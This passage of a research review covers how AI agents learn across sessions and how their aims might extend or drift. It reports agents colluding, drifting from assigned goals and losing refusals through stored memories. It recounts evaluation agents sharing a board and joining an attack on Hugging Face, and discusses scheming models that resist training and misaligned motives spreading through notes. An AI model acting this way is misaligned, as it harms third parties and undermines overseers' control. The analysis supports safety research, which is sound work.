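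Freezing the weights doesn't protect an agent from forgetting. GEPA, in the first row, forgot finance almost completely without changing any weights, because each round of rewriting optimised the prompt for the current subject. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* found losses even without rewriting. Agents failed at tasks they had previously solved because the harness had gained new tools, skills and helper agents, and in the worst case measured retention fell by 34.7%. Frozen weights do guarantee that a developer can undo the damage by restoring the old files.

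A comparison of eight methods on one small model can't show which is best. Some studies found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning when the model trains on its own attempts, but others found that it causes severe forgetting over a long series of tasks.

### Is stored text only a memo?

Notes and weights can both carry a lesson and both can lose it, but Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that they differ in kind. An agent that saves thousands of lessons to a file still starts every session with the same weights, so without the file it is only as capable as it was on its first day. They call this the frozen novice problem, after the finding that physics experts sort problems by underlying principle while beginners sort them by surface features. Beginners don't become experts just by rereading more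 worked examples.

They support the argument with a theorem about combinations. Suppose a field has k basic concepts, any two of which can be combined, which makes N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The agent has stored the answers for n of them. On a pair it hasn't stored, it retrieves some examples and gets the answer right with probability at most a. Its accuracy over all pairs can then be no higher than

n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

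With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If a is 60% and the target is 90%, the agent has to store three-quarters of the pairs, or about 3,700. A learner that changes its weights needs enough examples to identify the rule that governs the combinations. The number of examples depends on the rule's complexity, not on the number of pairs. For a simple rule, the paper's formula gives a few hundred, ignoring constant factors.

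The comparison depends on the value of a. If the model can work out the rule from the examples it retrieves, or if a note states the rule, a may be 90% or more, and the agent then needs no stored pairs to reach the target. Xu and colleagues accept that a frozen model can infer and apply abstract rules it finds in its context, and that the theorem doesn't apply where such a model already reaches the target. The theorem therefore shows how many stored pairs an agent needs in fields where notes don't teach the general rule, not that notes can't teach one. The comparison also favors weight updates by assuming a training method suited to the rule, which real fine-tuning may not be.

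Despite this reply, a skill held in notes still depends on the notes being available. If the harness loads a rule at the start of every session, a user will hardly notice any difference from a rule the model has learned, but the difference can be large if the harness has to find the rule among thousands.

The experiments Xu and colleagues cite have mixed results. In one, agents that trained on their own reflections beat agents that stored them as text, and the margin was larger on unfamiliar types of question. In others, retrieval was better for adding facts, or there was no difference. Xu and colleagues haven't tested their claim on a leading model. They say it would be refuted if a fixed model with notes consistently matched an updated one on new combinations, given the same experience and budget.

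### One teacher, two ways to pass on a lesson

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) came close to that test in *Continual-ARC*. Their learner meets 25 kinds of ARC-AGI-1 puzzle over 200 rounds. Each kind appears eight times, always with a new grid, so the learner can reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer. For each puzzle, it can request up to eight demonstrations and make up to eight wrong attempts. Each of these counts as one penalty point, and a failed puzzle counts as the full 16. Like Asawa and colleagues, they compare every learner with its own stateless baseline, and they measure the share of the baseline's penalty points that the learner avoids.

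After the 200 rounds, they froze the learner and tested it separately on fresh examples of the 25 familiar puzzles and on 100 new puzzles.

The main student was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and its teacher was GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger one. In some runs the teacher played all 200 rounds and left notes and programs for the student. In others, which used a method called DAgger, the student played, the teacher wrote out what it would have done in each situation the student got into, and the student was trained on those replies with a LoRA adapter.

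| What Qwen3.5-9B carried over | Saved on familiar puzzles | Saved on unseen puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes, in an ordinary harness | −1% | −1% |
| The demonstrations it had bought | 37% | −1% |
| One checked program per puzzle, replayed automatically | 65% | 3% |
| The teacher's notes and programs, with instructions to use them | 34% | −5% |
| Every file the teacher had saved, pasted into the prompt | 64% | 2% |
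| Weights trained on the teacher's replies | 57% | 29% |

On familiar puzzles, text did as well as training once it reliably reached the model. The fourth and fifth rows use much the same lessons, but moving them from a folder into the prompt nearly doubled the saving. The delivery problem is even clearer with GLM as the learner. When GLM returned to a puzzle, its harness delivered the right stored rule only about a quarter of the time. When the harness failed to deliver it, GLM used 23.7% of its budget, only slightly less than the 24.7% it used with no memory and more than twice what it used with the rule. Telling the model to store one tested program per puzzle and check those programs first raised its saving on familiar puzzles to 74%.

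Only the trained weights helped on unseen puzzles. The student solved between 47 and 52 of 100, up from between 13 and 26 before training. Lorica reports a larger increase, from about 18% to 62%, for a version in which two users shared a learner that trained on twice as many kinds of puzzle. That fits the spending results from Lenton and colleagues, in which the saving on unseen puzzles rose from 29% with one user to 40% with two.

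Part of the jump comes from a low starting point, because the untrained student was bad at operating the harness. In a plain loop without the harness, it solved about 32% of the unseen puzzles. Compared with that baseline, training with one user added roughly 17 points, not 30. When the untrained student was given the playing rules that its teacher had read, it solved between 22 and 33 puzzles. The low starting point and the missing rules don't explain the whole gain, and Lenton and colleagues conclude that the student also learned something general about these puzzles.

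This is the best evidence so far for Xu and colleagues' position, but the two routes didn't carry the same lessons. The teacher's files came to about 89,000 tokens, mostly programs for particular puzzles. Its training replies, including their reasoning, came to 21.3 million tokens, enough to fill this model's context window 162 times. Lenton and colleagues also tried more general text. They had the teacher write the student a letter with whatever would help most on future puzzles, but the student did no better on unseen ones. They also gave GLM the library of functions from which the familiar puzzles are built, and it mostly didn't use them. However, GLM already solved well over 90% of the unseen puzzles without training, so a library could have improved its results only slightly.

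That last figure means that a better model without this training did nearly twice as well as the trained student. The student also learned by copying a stronger model, which the strongest models can't do. Lenton and colleagues tried two methods that don't copy the teacher's replies in this way, and neither worked reliably. Reinforcement learning stalled after a few early wins because the student rarely won. In self-distillation, the student saw the teacher's move inside a tool's output, often mistook it for a move already made, and ended up playing worse than before.

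### The price of an update

Training the student over 200 rounds took 263 hours of GPU time, which cost about $1,180, and the teacher's replies cost another $71. After each round, the system tested whether further training improved predictions on held-out games. In 152 of 177 cases it didn't, and the system discarded the result. The student soon had little left to learn from one user's puzzles. It showed no measurable forgetting at any point, probably because each round replayed every earlier game. Replaying everything is practical for 200 puzzles, but for an agent with years of history, the developer would have to choose what to replay and would again face the problem of deciding in advance what will matter.

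Weight updates may create bigger problems than their expense. A developer can delete a false note, but there is no single entry to delete when a false belief is in the weights. Xu and colleagues, who want more learning in weights, recommend recording where each lesson came from, saving every version of the model, blocking updates that fail a set of regression tests, and putting new lessons in separate adapters that a developer can switch off. They call these measures requirements, not guarantees. If an attacker gets malicious text into the training data, its effects may be harder to find than a poisoned note and may reach every user of the model. Lenton and colleagues point out that a system learning from many people could also repeat to others what one person told it, a risk their benchmark doesn't measure.

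Frequent updates also weaken testing before release. At Composer's pace of one version every five hours, more than 30 newer versions could come out before a week-long test of one model finishes. Goodhart makes the same point about customers, who trust today's model because it is the one that worked yesterday.

### Do the weights have to change?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" that the industry wouldn't solve within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed on Patel's podcast some months later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer's article, which collects all four statements,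 also quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who thinks that scaling up existing systems will give results nobody can tell apart from human learning.

Patel gives the strongest version of Lambert's view in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, though his title and his complaint that the labs throw away their most valuable data support the opposite view. On this view of Lambert's, training is extremely wasteful, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The model's ability to learn within a session is what matters, and it keeps improving. New employees often take six months to become useful, so a context window that held six months of work would make weight updates unnecessary.

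The amount of text is less of an obstacle than it sounds. At one token a second, eight hours a day, six months of work comes to about 3.6 million tokens, which would fit in four of today's largest context windows. The harder question, raised under Pope's post, is whether knowledge that builds up in layers can form in a context window at all. A model trained only on books from before 1930 would probably produce less new physics after reading ten million tokens of modern physics in context than after training on them. This is an intuition that no experiment has tested at that scale, but the students in *Continual-ARC* fit the pattern on a small scale.

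The results support a position between the two. Notes suit facts that change, belong to one user or may need deleting, while weights suit general skills that must work on problems no note covers. An agent could keep its experience as text and later train on a selection of it. That leaves open who selects the experiences and what counts as success, the points where Composer went wrong.

As of late November 2026, the public evidence is against Douglas's forecast. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, written after the July attack on Hugging Face, describes continual learning as still consisting entirely of harnesses and text files loaded into the context. That overlooks Cursor but fairly describes most products. The comparison of eight methods found none that handled every kind of change, and Lenton and colleagues found that three ordinary harnesses running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna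 saved nothing measurable from experience unless someone told them what to store. However, Douglas never defined "satisfying", a month of the year remains, and a laboratory could have a method it hasn't published. Patel's forecast of a longer wait has held up so far, but only a year and a half of the several years he predicted has passed.

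## Could training across sessions produce aims that outlast a session?

An agent can keep everything it learns, in notes or in weights, and still aim only to finish its current task. When an agent does pursue an aim across many sessions, a user has often stated that aim. Outer training could also produce such an aim without anyone asking for it. How likely this is depends on two boundaries that are easy to confuse.

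An agent's memory and its training can span different lengths of time. Memory determines how much of its past the agent can use when it acts. Credit assignment during training determines how late a result can arrive and still change the weights behind the action that caused it. An agent's memory can cover years of work even if its training never credited an action for a result that came more than an hour later.

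### Four combinations of memory and credit

| | Credit ends with the session | Credit includes later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory ends with the session** | Rewards doing well now | Rewards leaving the environment in a good state for later |
| **Memory lasts** | Rewards good use of old notes, but not writing new ones | Rewards writing useful notes and giving up points now for more later |

Suppose a coding agent is trained on separate bug fixes, each in a fresh copy of the code. Training then gives it no reason to care what happens after the fix. If every session starts with notes someone else wrote, the agent also learns to read notes well, but it isn't rewarded for writing its own. If it has no notes but its reward depends on the state of the project ten sessions later, it may learn to write clear code, even though it won't remember writing it. Training rewards the agent for spending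 an afternoon mapping the codebase for next week only if its memory lasts across sessions and its reward depends on later sessions.

Suppose the agent has two options. Action A pays 1 point now and 0 next session, while action B pays 0 now and 3 next session. If training weights the next session's points by γ, the two are worth:

A = 1 + γ × 0 = 1

B = 0 + γ × 3 = 3γ

When credit ends with the session, γ is 0 and training favors A. When credit covers both sessions, training favors B if γ exceeds 1/3.

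Adding memory after training changes neither calculation, because the weights already reflect whichever reward the developer used. But memory during training can matter. If B is writing notes, for example, it earns 3 points only if the next session can read them.

Memory added at deployment also matters if the model already has a long-term aim. With notes, it can divide a plan into stages and record which stage it has reached, so it doesn't have to plan from the beginning in every session.

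### The episode that training rewards

Developers can be wrong about the span over which training assigns credit. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit a developer finds natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span over which training actively penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions.

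The incentivized episode can't be longer than the training run. If training runs from January to July, no result more than six months after an action can affect the weights. The episode is usually much shorter than that, but working out its actual length can require a close look at the training method.

Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that chooses once a day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. A simple policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when they bring more reward that day, learns to take the point, even though giving produces far more points over the whole of training. Today's agent chooses between 10 and 11 points if yesterday's agent gave, and between 0 and 1 if it didn't, so taking is better by one point either way. The update gives yesterday's choice no credit for the points it adds today.

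Training a transformer language model rewards computation that helps with later tokens as well as the next one, because later positions can use the work done at earlier ones. It would therefore be the opposite mistake to treat each token prediction as a separate episode and conclude that training never rewards a model for thinking further ahead.

### When short-sighted training fails to stay short-sighted

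Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether credit can reach further than a developer intended. They had in mind systems such as news recommenders. A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can score higher by predicting better or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict.

In their simplest test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

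| Reward now | Agent defects | Agent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains the agent half a point now and loses it a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The agent sees nothing before it moves and has no memory. Krueger and colleagues set the weight on future rewards to zero, so a short-sighted learner should defect.

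Agents trained with a standard learning method did not learn to cooperate. Adding population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, changed this. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards were the same and future rewards still had zero weight. A second test, in which a learner could make one number easier to predict by mispredicting another, gave the same pattern.

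Krueger and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that selection can look at results over a longer period than the learning method inside it, and so favor behavior whose benefits are delayed. But cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every step, which the second cause would explain. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its latest reward includes the benefit of that earlier move, and selection on that reward favors it.

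The researchers tested the second explanation with Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of what each action is worth. They again gave future rewards no weight, and this time they used no selection. An agent that usually repeats its last action usually gets 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects, so cooperation looks better for the present step than it is. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time, but only when the researchers started it with an artificial memory of defecting twice and a first state of cooperation. Without that start, it always defected.

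Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. They built the simulation so that recommendations changed users, and tested whether selecting recommenders for accuracy would increase the effect. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so weaker systems would not have shown it.

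A remedy called context swapping moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so when a learner cooperates, a competitor gets the benefit. Context swapping brought cooperation close to its normal level in the small tests, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting. The remedy didn't work in the news simulation.

A company adds a similar outer loop when it compares versions of an agent on month-long projects and keeps the best one, even if each weight update is based on the results of a single session. Carlsmith expects such loops to be much weaker than gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the weights. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma had only one adjustable number, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

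### Aims that go further than the credit

A model could also acquire a long-term aim that training never rewarded, because goals don't have time limits by default. Suppose training gives a model five minutes to solve a maths problem. The model might learn to want the problem solved within five minutes, or just to want it solved. Both aims produce the same behaviour until they conflict. A model with the second aim might spend its five minutes writing a letter urging mathematicians to solve it within the next century, and training would then penalise this behaviour.

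The penalty works only if training includes such conflicts. An agent trained without memory seldom faces a choice like B, because little it does can help a later session. Training therefore neither encourages nor discourages concern for later sessions. Once a developer adds a memory directory, the agent can face such choices for the first time, and its behaviour depends on how its aims happened to generalise.

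A developer can create the conflicts on purpose. Carlsmith imagines a model that is rewarded only for the gold coins it gets in the current episode, but has learned to want gold coins over all time. The developer can offer it fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and penalise it if it accepts. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that does understand might refuse the offer so that training doesn't change its aim.

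He also considers a stranger route, in which training extends an aim further into the future because the longer-term aim gets more reward. Suppose a model is curious only about the current episode, and its curiosity sometimes lowers its score. If it were also curious about the distant future, it would have a reason to score well now, so that its curiosity would survive training and it could satisfy that curiosity later. A change that gave the model this motive would raise its reward, so training could reinforce the change.

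Carlsmith's main doubt about this route is that gradient descent makes tiny changes, each of which has to raise the reward. Making a model's curiosity last slightly longer, for example, may give it no reason to cooperate with training. He compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and says no tiny change to the man's brain would make him plan for the far future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule the route out, because people have poor intuitions about what many small steps can achieve, as when some thought that eyes couldn't evolve.

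All of this assumes that the model has goals in a fairly strong sense. Carlsmith warns that its behaviour may instead come from a tangle of habits and local rules, in which case changing an aim would also mean changing much of what makes the model competent. Rewarding a model for results over a longer period, such as a month, might build some of the necessary habits, since it gives the model practice in thinking about distant consequences. Carlsmith thinks this makes aims that extend beyond that period somewhat more likely, but says he can't fully justify the intuition.

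### Credit in models that learn to manage memory

Researchers who use reinforcement learning to teach models to write notes have to pass credit back from a later result to an earlier note.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, trained models to read long documents in pieces of 5,000 tokens. After each piece, the model rewrote a memory of 1,024 tokens, and at the end it answered a question from the memory alone. Training gave every earlier rewrite the same credit for a correct answer. The training documents were about 60,000 tokens long, or roughly 12 pieces. The smaller of the two models they trained then answered 72% of questions correctly on texts of 3.5 million tokens, about 700 pieces, compared with 81% on texts of 7,000 tokens. The skill therefore worked over almost 60 times as many rewrites as training had credited for any one answer.

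*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to add, update, delete or ignore entries in a memory of conversations. In the paper's example, a user adopts a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. An untrained model treats this as a contradiction and deletes Buddy, while the trained one updates the entry to two dogs. The reward is 1 if a second model, whose weights stay fixed, then answers a question correctly from the edited memory. With a Llama model, the trained system scored 62.7%, against 45.7% for the memory software Mem0. A version trained to imitate GPT-5's choices instead scored 58.8%, so reward accounted for only a small part of the improvement. With a Qwen model, the two training methods scored almost the same.

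That reward judges one edit at a time, while *Learning to Remember* (2026) rewards each memory-writing session as a whole. The reward is the average result of the question-answering sessions that follow, plus half the share of the memory-writing session's tool calls that were valid. If three of four later answers are right and all the session's calls were valid, its reward is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25.

In *Memory-R2*, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) extended credit further, from 8 sessions to 16 and then 32. After the last session, they tested the final memory with questions about each session and used the answers to reward the edits made during that session. Under this method, a good note from session 3 gets no reward if the model deletes it in session 20. So they also returned to a saved copy of the memory, replayed one session several times from there, and compared the results. Because the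 sessions were fixed transcripts, the model could affect later ones only through its notes. It therefore learned to prepare for later questions, but not to influence what people do.

Training of this kind changes behaviour. *AtomMem* reports that its model at first mostly read its memory and neglected to maintain it, but that during training it read less and created, updated and deleted entries more.

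*Learning What to Remember* (2026) contains the closest counterpart to action B. It compares several ways of assigning credit to memory rewrites as a model extracts information from a long document. Credit that included results on later passages kept some rewrites that hurt the result on the current passage but helped on later ones. Short-sighted credit often produced rewrites that improved the current result but made later results worse. Only the long-sighted version consistently beat having no memory on both extraction tasks.

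Some researchers write the weight on later attempts directly into the reward. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, let an agent try the same task up to three times and write a reflection after each failure. The return for the first attempt is:

G₁ = g₁ + 0.6g₂ + 0.36g₃

where g is the reward from each attempt. With these weights, B beats A by 1.8 to 1. The next attempt's reward also trains the reflection. With the same number of attempts in training, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 points on the puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

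*MAGE* (2026) goes further and rewards the improvement from one attempt to the next. With two attempts, and ignoring discounting within an attempt, the first attempt's return is g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁), or (1 − γ)g₁ + γg₂. B then has the higher return when 3γ exceeds 1 − γ, so the threshold for γ falls from 1/3 to 1/4. A poor first attempt lowers the return less because it leaves more room to improve.

| System | Reward depends on | Reach of credit in training |
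|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, Memory-R1 | An answer after one edit | One edit |
| Yu and colleagues, MemAgent | The final answer about a document | About 12 rewrites |
| Jiang and colleagues | Success over repeated attempts | Three attempts at one task |
| Yan and colleagues, Memory-R2 | Answers from the final memory | Up to 32 recorded sessions |

Some training therefore already assigns credit across sessions, but for narrow tasks and mostly in small models. We also can't tell from a higher score whether a model cares about later sessions or has just learned good note-taking habits.

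Much less is public about the leading commercial models. OpenAI trains its models with the same retained reasoning and compaction that it used on ARC-AGI-3, so memory in that training extends past a single context window. OpenAI doesn't say what earns reward or how long after an action a result can still affect the reward. If the reward comes at the end of a task that includes several compactions, training would favor summaries that help finish that task. OpenAI has published nothing about whether training also rewards actions in one task for their results in a later one.

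Cursor retrains Composer on a five-hour cycle, so a problem that appears a week after an edit can't affect the update trained on that edit. For this product, the cycle roughly limits how delayed a consequence can be and still influence that update.

### Keeping credit short, and the pressure against it

Developers can design training so that an action gets no credit for rewards that arrive in later sessions. *MONA* (2025) proposes a way to do this without making agents useless for long projects. Training optimises only the reward for the next action, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how the action will turn out. In the example, an overseer who expects B to bring 3 points next session might give it 2 points of approval now. B then earns 2 points to A's 1, although no credit crosses the session boundary.

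The agent gains nothing from an effective plan if the overseer doesn't recognise it as good. This removes the reward for many hidden schemes, but also for good ideas the overseer doesn't understand. Carlsmith describes a similar arrangement in which an AI helps someone who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically. The AI proposes one step at a time and cares only about the reward for that step. If the person can recognise good steps, even ones they couldn't have invented, a series of short-term choices can reach a long-term result.

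Even then, assigning credit over a short period doesn't guarantee that a model's aims will be short-term. If the overseer is good at spotting steps that lead to profit in a year, a model could earn the most reward by aiming at profit in a year, which Carlsmith counts as a goal beyond the episode. He also worries that forecasts give less precise guidance than results. An overseer may see that a plan will probably make money in three years but miss the harm it does to others, so the reward wouldn't favor a model that avoids such harm over one that ignores it.

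Commercial incentives mostly favor longer horizons. Companies want agents that increase next year's profit, and in the experiments on memory rewrites and repeated attempts, performance improved when training credited actions for results further in the future. Carlsmith points out that real time is an obstacle, since a developer who waits a year for each result can't run many rounds of training. Simulation reduces this problem, because a single run of Vending-Bench can cover a year of running a vending machine, and 32 recorded conversations take far less time to replay than they took to hold.

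He also suggests that companies might build long-running agents from models trained on short episodes, and let the user's instructions supply the long-term goal. He thinks much valuable work, including finding bugs and running short experiments, doesn't require a model with long-term goals of its own.

Safety training complicates the case for short horizons. A developer wants a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. A model that didn't care what happened after the conversation would have no reason to refuse, unless training had taught it to treat the request itself as off limits.

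## Do an agent's goals hold, drift or spread when its memory persists?

Outer training gives a model the aims it has at release, but what an agent does after that also depends on its memory, which keeps changing. Two copies of the same model can act differently if only one reads a note that says "never ask this user for confirmation". A developer who has trained a model with acceptable aims therefore still has to find out whether the agent will act on them after months of accumulated experience.

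### How a stored belief can change what a goal covers

Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that memory can change an agent's goals in practice even if its weights don't change. He expects companies to give agents memory because people who can't form new memories are hard to employ in office work, however much they already know. He also notes that people's beliefs determine how they pursue their goals. For example, a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful and honest to people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems. If it saves this conclusion, it will apply the trained goal to a different set of beings in later sessions.

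Herd's last premise is that developers can't easily separate such beliefs from useful ones. A good employee learns where the firm files its reports, but also which deadlines matter and which customers need extra care. Lessons like these change what she treats as important, and an agent would have to learn them too.

A critic could argue that the child's goals never changed, because she already cared about animals and only learned a fact. This distinction makes little difference for predicting the agent's behaviour, but it matters for correcting it, because if the new behaviour depends on one stored belief, deleting that belief should restore the old behaviour.

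Reflection could have a larger effect. Agents often have conflicting goals, such as closing support tickets quickly and keeping customers satisfied. An agent that thinks about the conflict may look for and save a simpler principle that covers both, such as "minimise complaints". Following this principle is consistent with the old goals in familiar cases, but the agent could also follow it by making the complaints form hard to find. Herd calls this process "value crystallization" and thinks it could continue until the agent's values stop changing. He thinks the result is hard to predict and could be good or bad. His evidence from existing models was anecdotal, and he suggested testing the idea on simple agents in text-based virtual worlds.

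### Learning on the job and spreading through shared memory

Developers choose a model's training tasks and can leave out those that reward bad habits. After release, an agent learns from whatever its users give it. If a sales agent gets good ratings for exaggerating, and the developer trains it on those ratings, it may learn to exaggerate and perhaps to value honesty less in general. This risk is greatest with weight updates because they affect every session and nobody can read them. Notes about what earned good ratings could have a similar effect, but only in sessions where the agent sees them.

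An agent could also pass a goal on to others. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how a rare motive could spread this way. In its example, an AI system sometimes objects to how its developer treats AIs. It usually does nothing lasting about this, but occasionally it writes a note urging later sessions to care about the issue. If those sessions agree and write more notes, the motive becomes more common and may eventually become strong enough to set the AI against the developer.

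The argument also implies that long-term aims would tend to build up in shared memory, even if they were rare at first. An agent with a long-term aim in one session has a reason to influence later sessions, whereas an agent concerned only with its current task does not.

Whether a motive spreads depends on how many later sessions acquire it from each session that has it. Suppose a session with the motive writes a note about it with probability w, k later sessions read the note, and each reader adopts the motive with probability a. The average number of new cases is then

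R = w × k × a

In an invented example, one in ten sessions with the motive writes a note about it, 50 later sessions read each note, and 10% of those adopt the motive. R, the average number of new cases each case directly causes, is then 0.5, and each original case leads to one more on average (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on) before the chain ends. If 30% adopt it, R is 1.5 and the motive keeps spreading. Two of Redwood Research's suggestions, separate memories and regular deletion, could work because they reduce the number of later sessions that read each note.

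| How goals could change | What has to happen | Are notes enough? |
|---|---|---|
| New beliefs | A saved conclusion changes what a trained goal covers | Yes |
| Reflection | The agent reconciles conflicting goals and saves the result | Yes |
| Learning on the job | Feedback rewards behaviour the developer would not have chosen | Yes for habits the agent can look up, but a change that survives without notes needs weight updates |
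| Spread | Later sessions read about a rare motive and adopt it | Yes, if sessions share them |

Motives could also spread through shared code, workplace chat or regular training on the agents' own conversations. Redwood Research thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback is a less likely route, because people decide which behaviour to reinforce. In May 2025 it called the whole risk speculative and knew of no clear example.

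Several of these changes could also happen in sequence. An agent might pick up a bad habit at work, turn it into a principle when it reflects, and then pass the principle on.

### Drift inside one context window

An agent can depart from its goal without acquiring a new one. It may have lost track of its instructions, in which case repeating them should help, or it may be copying examples in its context, in which case removing them should help. The evidence for a new, lasting goal would be stronger if the agent pursued it in situations unlike any of the examples and gave something up to do so.

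Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested these explanations in a simulated investment firm. They measured goal drift, a gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from its assigned goal. The agent's standing instructions, or system prompt, told it to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received emails and news stories that argued for the opposite goal but never ordered it to switch. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without this pressure and 60% with it had a drift score of 0.2.

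When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, the four models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The scores fell sharply when the prompt added that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions. Much of the drift in this test therefore came from weak instructions.

In a harder test, agents had instructions to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Longer profit phases generally led to more drift, mostly because agents failed to sell the shares they had bought for profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift even after 64 simulated quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters.

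To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Almost all the drift scores fell well below their original level, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main problem. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies and actions with random strings. Drift rose with the number of strings. An agent can't adopt an aim from random strings, so this result suggests imitation. The researchers call it only suggestive evidence because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

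The agents also had to state their goals at the end. GPT-4o mini named something close to the competing goal in a large majority of runs. The model may have adopted a new goal, but the same misleading examples were in its context when it answered, so imitation could explain both the answer and the trades.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had these models take over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. In a longer test in which the goal changed partway through, most models recognised the current goal and invested new money correctly, but kept unsuitable shares from the earlier phase.

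This kind of takeover resembles a new session reading an old transcript, although here everything happened within one context. The setting made a large difference. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, but Sonnet usually switched when it could reason before acting. Menon and colleagues add that an agent that resists drift may be hard to correct if its goal is bad.

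### Learning the wrong lesson from success

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, gave agents feedback that rewarded one behaviour on easy tasks, then tested the agents on hard ones. For each maths problem, an agent could reason directly, which deducted 0.2 points, or use a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The harness kept a history of the easy problems in the agent's context, and the weights didn't change between rounds.

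On easy problems, the tool usually wastes half a point. On hard ones it is worth using if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points, since 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. After five rounds of easy problems, however, the agents also used the tool less on hard problems:

| Hard problems | Tool use before | Tool use after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
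| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to use the tool | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The agents' own rewards fell, though Han and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards self-interested strategies. With the stated deductions, the model in the last row went from about 2.5 points per hard problem to about 2.0. An agent that had started to care more about points would have kept using the tool where it earned more points. These agents seem instead to have copied a habit that worked on easy problems.

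The researchers also tested how behaviour spreads among eight agents that could see one another's choices. In one game, colluding raised an agent's capital by 20% if enough others joined and cut it by 20% if too few did, while refusing left it unchanged. Colluding therefore increased capital on average if its chance of success was above 50%. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes drew in more agents, including some that the researchers had trained not to collude. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged the others, and collusion often fell to almost zero by the third round.

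The agents' wish to earn more could have stayed the same while their beliefs about one another changed. That explanation fits Herd's argument better than the idea that they adopted a new aim, and it shows that a shared record can suppress bad behaviour when the behaviour fails.

In a real incident in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a security evaluation shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The board served as shared memory because agents could build on what others had found. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. The agents spread a plan through shared memory, but by METR's account its purpose came from the evaluation they were already doing, not from a new goal that outlasted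 it.

### When experience weakens refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how ordinary work affects an agent's safety training. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of software problems three times and saved strategies from its attempts. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests. With the saved strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

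Advice on how to finish programming tasks may have pushed the agent to treat every request as another task to finish, so it hadn't necessarily become more willing to do harm. When Shao and colleagues told it that its memories were only for reference and that it should decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9%, which only partly reversed the effect.

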